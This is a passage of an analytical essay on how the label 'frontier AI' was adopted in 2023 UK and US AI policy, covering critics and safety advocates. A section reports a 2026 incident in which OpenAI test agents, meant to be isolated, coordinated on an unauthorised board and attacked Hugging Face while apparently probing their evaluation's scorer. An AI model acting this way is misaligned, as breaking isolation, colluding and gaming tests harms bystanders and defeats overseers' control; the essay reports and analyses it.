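In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, Hogarth described AI safety as an under-resourced field and did not mention AGI. The taskforce's September report, which he appears to have written himself, contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" and does not mention human extinction. In his April essay, Hogarth had written that an AI with superhuman skill at writing software could help people develop cyber weapons. The September report describes much the same danger, but from an AI that is only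 approaching human ability.

His choice of colleagues suggests that his concerns had changed less than his language, as one would expect if "frontier AI" was a substitute for the older terms. Besides Christiano, he brought in David Krueger, whose Cambridge research group worked on alignment, and announced partnerships with ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety.

But Hogarth had also changed jobs. A chair reporting on recruitment and partnerships has less reason to discuss the end of humanity than an essayist does, and a government report probably reflects other people's preferences as well as its author's. In the report he joked, about a colleague's job title, that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'". The Frontier AI Taskforce gave only one reason for its new name, which was the risks at the frontier. Hogarth had also used the word before, in his April essay, which referred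 to people "at the frontier of AI" and to "frontier hardware".

The taskforce did not owe its existence to the word "frontier", which limits how much the new name can have achieved. By 18 June, while the organisation was still named after foundation models, the UK government had committed the £100 million, appointed Hogarth and announced the summit, and companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth's essay had appeared only about two months earlier, so "God-like AI" evidently didn't disqualify him in the prime minister's eyes. Other officials may have been less tolerant, and a milder term may have helped him work with them later.

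### Two vocabularies at OpenAI

Unlike Hogarth, who switched from one vocabulary to another, OpenAI used both at once. On 22 May 2023, its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", raised the possibility of existential risk and proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 5 July, in *Introducing Superalignment*, Sutskever and Jan Leike warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. They admitted that nobody knew how to stop such a system from "going rogue", and promised a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date for work on the problem. The next day, OpenAI published the white paper on frontier AI.

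The May post thanks Jade Leung and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who also co-wrote the white paper. They clearly knew the vocabulary of superintelligence, so unfamiliarity does not explain its absence from the white paper's definition.

One explanation is that the texts were for different audiences. The 5 July post was partly a job advertisement for machine-learning researchers, while the white paper was about regulation. The May post doesn't fit this explanation, because it was also about regulation but had "superintelligence" in its title.

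The difference in subject explains more. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were writing about systems that might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and excluded less capable models from the strict oversight they proposed. Anderljung and colleagues were writing about models that might be only one generation away. Both texts nonetheless envisaged audits or other outside scrutiny, and possibly licences, for models above some threshold of capability or risk, and lighter treatment for the rest. A reader of both could see the white paper's proposals as a first step towards governing superintelligence, though it doesn't present them that way. The white paper also states that being named as a contributor does not imply an employer's endorsement, so it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's communications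 strategy than the two posts are.

By October OpenAI was using the two vocabularies together. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* begins with the company's mission of building safe AGI and with risks that range "from the systems we have today to the furthest reaches of superintelligence". It then turns to frontier AI models, using the Frontier Model Forum's definition. In December Aleksander Mądry, the company's head of preparedness, described the same range more mildly at a US Senate forum. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he described risks "from the more near-term risks to the longer-term ones" and said he would focus on catastrophic risk. The milder wording looks like tact, although "catastrophic risk" is not a reassuring phrase.

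People at OpenAI explained their choice of words by what the words meant. Sutskever and Leike wrote in a footnote that they chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. A commenter under Guest's post quoted Sutskever as regretting that his side had "doubled down" on "AGI", which he found confusing because it emphasised generality above all. He said GPT-3 was already general, but people wanted the term to mean human-level competence as well. Neither explanation mentions how the words would sound to officials.

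### Amodei and "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more open about the role of tone. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the possible benefits of AI, he wrote about "powerful AI" and listed several things he wanted to avoid, including "sci-fi" baggage and grandiosity. He was often put off by the way AI company leaders and public figures concerned with AI risk talked about the world after AGI, as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to discuss technological goals in essentially religious terms. Hogarth's "God-like AI" is an obvious example of this kind of language.

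Here Amodei, a company leader, says he chose his language partly for how it would come across. But he was describing his own essay, about a year after the British government had adopted "frontier AI", so his remark is only indirect evidence of anyone's motives in 2023. "Powerful AI" is also a closer substitute for "AGI" than "frontier AI" is. Amodei used it for the technology he expected to arrive, not just for the best models of the day, so he could drop an awkward word and still discuss where AI was heading.

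"Powerful AI" is not obviously a safer choice either. In 2023, Guest thought "powerful AI systems" might sound exciting, attractive or scary, which could make people more willing to reduce the risks, more eager to race, or both.

In 2026 Amodei published a follow-up about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged it was meant for someone who knew the basics, hadn't thought much about the subject and was "willing to listen given the source". This is close to what Eisenberg meant by amplifying existing beliefs about a speaker. Readers who already respect the head of an AI company will probably take a warning from him more seriously than the same warning from an activist, whichever term each uses.

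## The view that it made speculation and company interests look technical

Critics of the AI industry can agree that "frontier AI" was a tactful name and object to it for that reason. A minister who says that superintelligence may destroy humanity is making a claim that others can dispute, but one who sets up a programme on frontier AI risk seems only to be naming a technical field. Yet the danger-based definition of the term contains a forecast, since no model was known to meet it in 2023. In the relative sense, "frontier AI" means the most capable models. The few companies that build them know best which models those are, so a government that wants to regulate them has to begin by asking the companies.

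### Objections before and after Bletchley

Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, at first thought the summit could help raise regulatory standards around the world, but he worried about who would set the agenda (Stilgoe 2023, *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*). At a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, often called a milestone in responsible innovation, biologists agreed guidelines for the first genetic engineering. The scientists whom the guidelines would govern had set the agenda, and Senator Ted Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private". A 2017 meeting on AI copied the Asilomar model and, in Stilgoe's judgement, produced weak and speculative principles.

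Stilgoe accepted that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had resigned from Google over his fears, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had given important warnings. But governments couldn't work out what to do next from warnings. He wanted to hear from people whose livelihoods AI might disrupt, because without them governments risked "governing an imaginary technology rather than a real one".

In October, after the government published the summit's agenda, he concluded that it had wasted the opportunity. Making Science Public quotes his post, in which he called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary" and asked for a conversation about people's "actual hopes and fears for AI".

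More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made a similar complaint in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023), whose organisation, Connected by Data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, quotes it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla, described the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", and added that the corporations building those systems were also trying to shape the rules. They wanted ministers to deal with harms that people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being profiled for a loan by postcode.

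Stilgoe and the signatories objected mainly to the agenda. Gina Helfrich objected to the word itself in *The harms of terminology* (2024), urging readers in her subtitle to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Other researchers still use the term. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, for example, cites her as a critic but adopts the term, with a definition close to the British government's.

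The critics make four charges, and a reader can accept any one without the others: that the risks are imaginary, that discussing them draws attention from present harms, that the companies gain authority and protection from rivals, and that the word "frontier" evokes conquest and progress.

### Whether the risks are imaginary

"Imaginary" can mean that something is impossible or only that it hasn't happened yet. Making Science Public also quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, who made a strong version of the charge. He said that AI poses many dangers but that there is "no existential threat or any evidence for one".

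To establish this, critics would have to show that the dangerous capabilities can't arise, or that the people predicting them have no good grounds. Pointing out that models lacked those capabilities in 2023 isn't enough, because Anderljung and colleagues were worried about the next generation. But a government doesn't turn a forecast into knowledge by publishing it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee took a middle position. The committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and could distract policymakers, but it would not rule out catastrophe, partly because there were no early-warning indicators.

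An incident in July 2026 made the broad form of the charge much harder to defend. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage.

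METR, the evaluation organisation formerly called ARC Evals, then investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The white paper had named offensive cyber capabilities and evading human control as dangers. The attack was plainly an example of the first, though perhaps a mild one, and the unauthorised board partly resembled the second. Less than three years had passed since Stilgoe called the risks on the summit's agenda mostly imaginary.

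But the incident is poor evidence about human extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test, so only their choice of target was surprising. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is very different from seeking power over people. OpenAI also moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. The technology newsletter Stratechery, on its page *Hugging Face*, calls the hack accidental and its lessons more encouraging than people realise.

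Critics could even cite the incident as support for the regulation they had always wanted, since a company had harmed a bystander with a product that it failed to secure. But the incident also blurs their distinction between present harms and future risks, because a danger that the white paper expected from the next generation of models had become a present harm by 2026. The charge therefore fails for cyberattacks and for agents that go beyond their instructions, though the incident provides little evidence either way about extinction.

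### Whether attention moved away from present harms

Even a real risk can distract people from a more urgent one. The editors of *Nature* argued in 2023 that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute applied this argument to the Bletchley summit in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024). He said that frontier AI should not be an excuse to avoid regulating the well-established harms of current systems, and that the summit's focus had left a large body of research on AI ethics and regulation "effectively being ignored".

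*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from addressing present harms.

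For a given effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone even then. Investment in generative AI did rise, nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and also made people more worried. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper is not a neutral review, but readers can check these arguments for themselves.)

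The best direct test of the distraction argument studied members of the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

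Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter, although not every study included all three questions. If the distraction argument were right, reading about extinction should have made people less concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

Headlines about existential risk did not generally distract people from AI's immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered them. The increase in immediate-harm ratings was smaller in the third study and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Whichever headlines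 people had read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Only one of the several results supports the critics, and only weakly. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (the adjusted *p*-value was 0.051, and the threshold is 0.05). The third study was larger and found no such drop, but it recruited only Americans, while half of the people in the second study were British, so there could still be an effect in Britain.

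A more important limit is that Hoes and Gilardi's experiment measured only what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but a government has a fixed number of staff and a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, so attention to one subject may well come at the expense of another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, likewise takes the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

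At Bletchley, the label did affect the agenda, because it defined the summit's subject. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) explained that the highly capable general-purpose models it covered were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Employers can dismiss workers by algorithm, and banks can profile borrowers by postcode, with much simpler software. Most of the examples in the civil society letter therefore fell outside the summit's definition, however important ministers thought they were.

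Present risks still received some attention despite the summit's narrow focus. Anderljung and colleagues had also called for action on present systems, and proposed their rules as an addition to laws for particular uses of AI. When the government released its reports on frontier AI shortly before the summit, one academic quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* was relieved that they gave more attention to known, near-term risks. The declaration signed at Bletchley mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, although *After the Summit* (2023) considers these outside the scope of its resolutions.

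To prove that the government neglected present harms because of frontier AI, critics would need to show that ministers dropped a law, or moved staff and money elsewhere. The funding figures don't show such a move. In June 2023 the government announced a programme on responsible AI, with £31 million over five years and Stilgoe on its leadership team. The taskforce received more than three times as much, but ministers had promised that money before "frontier" was in its name, so the new label can't explain the difference.

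### Authority for the companies, and protection from rivals

The charge that companies gained authority is easier to document because it rests on who wrote the definitions and who took part in the discussions. Two of the white paper's three main contributors worked at OpenAI, and the British government's definition for the summit was very close to the Frontier Model Forum's. The summit's critics also said the government had kept them at a distance. The signatories of the open letter called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", and Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who decide the future of AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre summit engagement* cites extensive public consultation before the summit, but that consultation covered a broader set of proposals for regulating AI.

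Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives were never the only people raising the alarm. When the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it alongside company leaders. This rebuts the claim that the companies invented the fear, but not the objection from the academic quoted by Oxford Sparks. That academic welcomed the wider scope of the government's reports but thought that effective regulation starts from a society's values, and that "frontier AI" instead lets the private sector determine what is possible and appropriate to regulate.

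Companies can have this kind of influence without any bad intentions. *AI Safety Summit*, by the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, mentions the cynical explanation that companies want to protect their market power, capture regulation and build hype, but adds that well-meaning technologists would naturally find the newest systems more interesting than "duller – but more immediate – harms". AlgorithmWatch also compares the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in one year with the roughly €2 million a year that a leading philanthropic fund spends on advocacy. The gap is large, but the comparison is between a whole industry's lobbying on every subject and the spending of a single fund.

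A 2026 slide deck, *Misdirection frontier models 2026*, gives a more specific reason to doubt that "frontier" is a purely technical category. It lists "compute & capital to burn", market power, user data and brand as parts of frontier AI, along with technical work. If that is right, a government that makes "frontier AI" the subject of its policy is partly singling out the richest firms in the market.

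It is unclear whether the label protected those firms from rivals, and the critics disagree about what the companies wanted. In The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023), the AI researcher Deborah Raji thought Sunak's call not to rush into regulation resembled the message of American corporate representatives. She expected companies to play down harms and resist laws that threatened their profits. A company that wanted protection from rivals would instead ask for strict rules that it could afford to follow and smaller competitors could not.

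So far, governments' actions fit Raji's account better. In an article for the European University Institute, David Leslie and his co-authors describe the results of the 2023 initiatives as voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" safety institutes, far too weak for the historic danger that officials had announced. Such weak rules keep few competitors out. The licences that the white paper suggested might have kept out more, but President Trump's 2026 order doesn't require them, and California's vetoed bill would have spared developers of cheaper models. There is good evidence that companies influenced the definition and the agenda, but much less that the label shielded them from competition.

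### What the word "frontier" evokes

In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), on the blog Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier call the metaphor itself scary because of what Americans have done at earlier frontiers. Land grabs and gold rushes depended on the idea that territory was available for the taking, which provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". They think this idea could do the same for AI. By analogy, a company that sees itself as a pioneer may treat other people's data or work as open land and assume that someone else will take it if the company hesitates.

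The history they cite is real, but it doesn't show that the term "frontier AI" changes people's views. To show that, researchers would have to give some people a text about "frontier AI" and others the same text about "advanced AI", then compare how much each group favoured fast development, regulation or freedom for companies. Hoes and Gilardi varied the story people read about AI rather than the term for it, so their experiment doesn't settle what effect the label has.

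It's also unclear which association of "frontier" would be stronger. Brigitte Nerlich compared the word to the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit, because it suggests pioneering innovation to some people and existential danger to others. In her view, the white paper's definition had replaced the invitation to explore with a sign reading "danger ahead". The warning may not discourage everyone, since danger is part of a frontier's appeal.

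The charge that "frontier" carries the glamour of conquest is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that "frontier AI" was a neutral name for contested claims. A critic might answer that the term sounds technical while its associations influence listeners without their noticing, but that is a claim about how listeners react, and some clearly did notice. Before the summit, the Institute for the Future of Work contrasted its own event with talks about the "future 'x-risk' of 'god-like' Frontier AI", connecting the new label with Ian Hogarth's old one. The metaphor is a fair reason for a writer to choose another word, but nobody has shown that it caused anything governments did.

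### No preference for "AGI"

These critics thought "frontier AI" kept too much of the forecast implied by "AGI" and "superintelligence", and few of them would have preferred officials to use those terms instead. In 2023 Stilgoe wanted governments to stop "fixating on utopian dreams or existential risks". The AI Now Institute, which signed the letter to Sunak, later published *The AGI Mythology*. *The AGI Mythology* argues that the industry's boosters and people who warn of existential risk both help to sustain a vision of AI with supreme capabilities.

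Critics of the term would prefer either a plainer description or a different subject. The 2026 slides use "advanced AI", "flagship models" and "very large models", which at least don't imply new territory. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, writing about wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography and calling the products responsible "so-called artificial-intelligence tools".

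## The view that it hid what safety advocates feared

Some safety advocates complain that "frontier AI" made a real danger sound manageable, whereas critics of the industry thought it lent credibility to a fantasy. A minister who heard in 2023 that governments should test frontier AI might have pictured something like a new drug, which a regulator can examine, approve and later withdraw. These safety advocates feared that companies would build a system nobody could withdraw, and they wanted governments to stop the companies from building it.

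An early example is Andrea Miotti's *Taking control* (October 2023), a set of proposals for the Bletchley summit. Miotti worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture. He listed the names people used for what the leading companies were trying to build, including AGI and superintelligence. Ian Hogarth, he wrote, had "more aptly" called it "godlike AI" because of the immense capabilities it would have. Miotti did not think such systems existed yet. He judged the frontier systems of 2023 powerful enough to inspire action but "not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks".

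Miotti thought the danger came from "scaling", by which he meant building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. "Frontier AI", at least in the relative sense, refers to the point companies have reached in that process, while "godlike AI" refers to where he thought it would end. By his account, no frontier model in 2023 could threaten humanity, so examining those models would have revealed little about what he feared.

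Yet Miotti used "frontier AI" freely. He praised the summit's focus on frontier systems and extinction risks, and he wanted a single international body to carry out all critical "Frontier AI research". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also used the term, in one of the most radical demands made about AI. The objective of its 2024 communications strategy is to convince major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". The term alone can't have hidden what these advocates feared, so their complaint makes more sense as an objection to what people left out when they used this kind of language.

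### What went unsaid

Definitions of frontier AI describe what models can or might do, but leave out what their makers intend. Miotti wrote that companies focused on scaling were trying to create AI that surpasses human performance. OpenAI had publicly announced this aim in posts that used the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", but an official who read only about frontier models could have missed it.

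The advocates also think that losing control of an AI system is a different kind of problem from releasing a dangerous product. When a product fails, the company recalls it and regulators write a better rule. Miotti argued that governments can't wait for evidence from failures when a failure might be human extinction. MIRI gave a similar reason for not building demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities. It thought that nobody could yet demonstrate the capabilities that concerned it most, and that by the time anyone could, it would be too late. Anderljung and colleagues listed evading human control as a dangerous capability, but only as the last of four examples. A reader could take it for one more hazard to test for, whereas the advocates think it could make every later remedy useless.

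This led Miotti to propose a worldwide ban on developing any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. The only exception would be a secure international facility called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Under the white paper's proposals, by contrast, a company that met the safety standards could release its model. President Biden's executive order, issued the same month as Miotti's proposal, set its general threshold a hundred times higher than his, and companies above it only had to report to the government.

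Under Miotti's plan, companies working somewhat below the cap would have to show that a system was safe before building it, as builders of nuclear reactors do. He admitted that AI experts did not know how to show this, so the requirement might also have stopped much of the work below the cap. MIRI asks for an outright halt, though it still hopes that humanity will build smarter-than-human systems once people know how to do so safely.

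Finally, the milder language left out how likely the advocates thought disaster was. "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", a post by Connor Leahy and Gabe, both associated with Conjecture, gave "more than a 10% chance we all die" if AGI progress continued. The post appeared about a week before the summit. Miotti cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

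Nate Soares of MIRI objected even to the word "risk". In the discussion under his 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he wrote that people use "risks" for unlikely possibilities. He argued that someone who sees a car heading for a cliff should shout "stop", not suggest a conversation about "gravity risks". He added that talk of mitigating extreme risks lets a speaker treat them as tiny one day and large the next.

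"Frontier AI risk" leaves open how likely the harm is, but officials who used the term were not necessarily understating the risk they believed in. The Government Office for Science reported that many experts considered an existential threat highly unlikely, a view openly at odds with Leahy and Gabe's.

### Agreeing to a risk that nobody has described

The moral case for plain speech is about consent. Hogarth wrote in his April 2023 essay, in a passage Miotti quotes, that it felt "deeply wrong" for a few private companies to make decisions that might affect every life on Earth without democratic oversight. A similar argument applies to government advisers. Suppose they describe a manageable product risk but privately think there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die. If the government lets companies continue because of that advice, it has not consented to the one-in-ten chance, because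 nobody disclosed it.

Leahy and Gabe called such advisers liars. The two had discussed pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and said that too many of them thought stopping AGI progress would be great but infeasible, and so would advocate something feasible instead. These people believed that voicing extreme views would damage their credibility, so they would keep those views quiet while avoiding outright falsehoods. Leahy and Gabe argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive.

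Many readers rejected that definition. The most popular comment under the post said that "mislead" would have been a fairer word, and that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is dishonest only if they misstate their real preference elsewhere. A follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, complained about replies of this kind. One critic had argued that leaving something out can't be lying, because witnesses in court must separately swear to tell "the whole truth".

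Some people who disliked the accusation still accepted the more important point, that officials might have ended up with a false picture. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, contributor OliviaJ agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words for it. OliviaJ had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Gabe, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

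The argument from consent is weaker than it looks for Britain in 2023, because officials there had already heard the danger described bluntly. Company leaders and prominent scientists had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in May, and the government had appointed Ian Hogarth, who wrote "God-like AI", to run its taskforce.

Officials may not have known how many of the milder advisers agreed with the blunt ones. Leahy and Gabe reported that people had often told them they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community opposed an immediate stop. They blamed this on colleagues who privately wanted a stop but publicly endorsed something else. If they were right, the tactful advisers' silence made the people giving the warning seem isolated, which gave officials reason to discount it. In that case, defenders of tact can't answer the criticism by pointing out that other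 people were giving the warning.

Nobody has shown how common this was. Leahy and Gabe did not name the people who confided in them. MIRI also claimed that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private and gave "the watered-down version of the message" in public, but did not name them either.

### Moderate belief and understatement

Choosing a milder word is not dishonest if the speaker holds the milder view, and Soares's own examples depend on this. In the discussion of his post, he criticised the remark that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, but only when it comes from someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. A biologist who worries mainly about pathogens could say the same thing candidly. Soares's test is whether speakers have communicated the core of the situation, and how dire it is, as they see it.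 Another commenter, who did not share his view that building superintelligence would kill everyone, thought the advice still worked for a more moderate claim, such as that there is a real existential threat and society should do more about it.

Outsiders can't apply this test to a text without knowing what its authors believe, and joint texts are particularly hard to judge. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains within that decade or the next. One participant in a discussion of company safety policies called this "a bit of a severe understatement" and thought AI was more likely than not to outperform people in *all* critical domains in that time. Some signatories may have agreed with this participant, while others may have thought the published wording was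 strong enough. The same uncertainty applies to the white paper on frontier AI, which had 24 authors.

The evidence is sometimes better for individuals. Leahy and Gabe accused Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board, of "the loudest silence". Christiano was promoting responsible scaling policies, in which a company states what dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, what safeguards those capabilities would require, and when it would have to pause. On 24 October 2023, the same day as their post, he published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, in which he wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, and that a global, enforced pause that included computing hardware would reduce risk further than company policies could.

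But Christiano also thought the current risk was low enough to justify continued development under a sufficiently good plan. He argued that a pause only in the West might drive development into countries with laxer rules and lead to faster catch-up later. His disagreement with Leahy and Gabe, which he stated publicly, was therefore partly about what would work.

Holden Karnofsky, who had defined "transformative AI" in 2016, came closer to what they were describing. He had spent much of the previous few months promoting responsible scaling policies, and several people had told him it would help to know whether he favoured a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, published three days after Christiano's post, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies developed sufficiently advanced AI relatively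 soon and on something like the current path. An official who knew him only as a supporter of company safety policies might not have guessed that he held these views.

Karnofsky acknowledged that people could mistake his lack of active advocacy for opposition to a pause. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. One reader reasonably asked how much these ties had influenced his preference for the milder policy, though the answer would be hard to establish.

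People can decline to call for a pause because they expect governments to carry it out badly, or because they think it would be an excellent policy but has no chance of being adopted. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post pointed out that advocates of candour object only to the second reason. People can have both reasons to some degree, as Christiano did.

Under Soares's post, a commenter speaking for people who put the chance of disaster at around 25% explained that they could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" because they thought a coalition to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse. The commenter compared such a coalition to the Iranian leftists who argued that the Shah's regime should end, which was true in a sense but left open what would replace it. Another commenter replied that many people end up telling outsiders that stopping AI is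 naive, even though they would stop it if they could. The first commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake and admitted to having sometimes made it. This is one of the few first-hand admissions of understatement, rather than an accusation against unnamed colleagues.

These disputes were mostly about policies, and neither Leahy and Gabe nor Soares in his post discussed the phrase "frontier AI". The label that angered their side in 2023 was "responsible scaling". Miotti quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said it sounded as if it came from "the same lobbying firm that coined 'clean coal'". Christiano partly agreed. He thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not "responsible", and he worried that the name might give a false sense of security. "Frontier" is a less serious case because it doesn't imply that anyone is being careful.

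### Whether softened claims lead to softened policy

The advocates of candour also argue that tact doesn't work. MIRI expects legislators to weaken any proposal through compromise, so it thinks a campaign that begins with a compromise will end with even less. In its view, governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if policymakers understand that misaligned systems smarter than people would kill everyone. It accepts that, in the short term, officials may discount its views or stop inviting it to meetings.

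Soares's main example in *A case for courage* is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He summarized the resulting bill as more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had described AI regulation as an obstacle to competition with China, and J. D. Vance had described it as something that would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares inferred that politicians saw an attempt to control an ordinary industry. He thought this was understandable, because people who really believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners notice when something seems "fishy".

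A friend of his who had helped write the bill drew the opposite conclusion, that it had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if the drafters had watered it down a little more. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. In the comments he recalled telling the drafters that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. He did not name anyone when a critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The critic argued that the companies and investors lobbying against it surely would not have.

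Soares is betting that public understanding matters more than a modest law. If annual reports can't prevent a catastrophe, little is lost when a bill fails. The same critic thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and on that view its defeat was a real loss. Much of the disagreement about strategy is about how much danger a modest measure can remove, which plainer language would not settle.

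Understatement can also mislead the adviser. Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest remark from anyone else was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including recursive self-improvement and a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. If the story is representative, some advisers were softening their message for people whose fears already went beyond it. But this is a single story about an unnamed official, and Soares reports a friend's caution that even if plain speech worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

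Governments can also adopt soft policy after hearing blunt claims. Before the Bletchley summit, Miotti said he would call it "adequate" if governments acknowledged that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit scaling, and "insufficient" if they endorsed voluntary measures that left companies to govern themselves. The voluntary commitments that followed were much closer to "insufficient", even though British officials had heard the blunt claims. Ministers may have had reasons to avoid strict rules that no choice of words would have changed, such as a wish to attract AI companies.

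### What smaller measures could build

Defenders of the milder approach reply that governments needed to learn about AI before they could judge the larger danger. Christiano made a similar argument for company policies, which he thought would show governments what companies already did, make serious precautions seem legitimate, and build up procedures and experience that regulation would need. Karnofsky added that good regulation would be very hard to design, so somebody should try a first version and learn from its faults. He thought that even people who considered the dangers remote could agree that certain test results would justify a pause. Getting them to prepare for a pause at all, he thought, would be the most valuable step.

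Both were writing about companies, but their reasoning applies at least as well to governments. A state is more likely to recognise a dangerous model if it employs people who have tested advanced models than if its officials have only read essays about superintelligence.

Even the advocates of a halt relied on this kind of expertise, because their proposals required somebody in government to understand AI models. Miotti wanted governments to register large training runs, employ a small team to monitor them, and hold regular drills in which officials practised shutting systems down, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. He suggested that Hogarth's taskforce could check that developers had proved their systems safe. MIRI asks governments to install an "off-switch", controls that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

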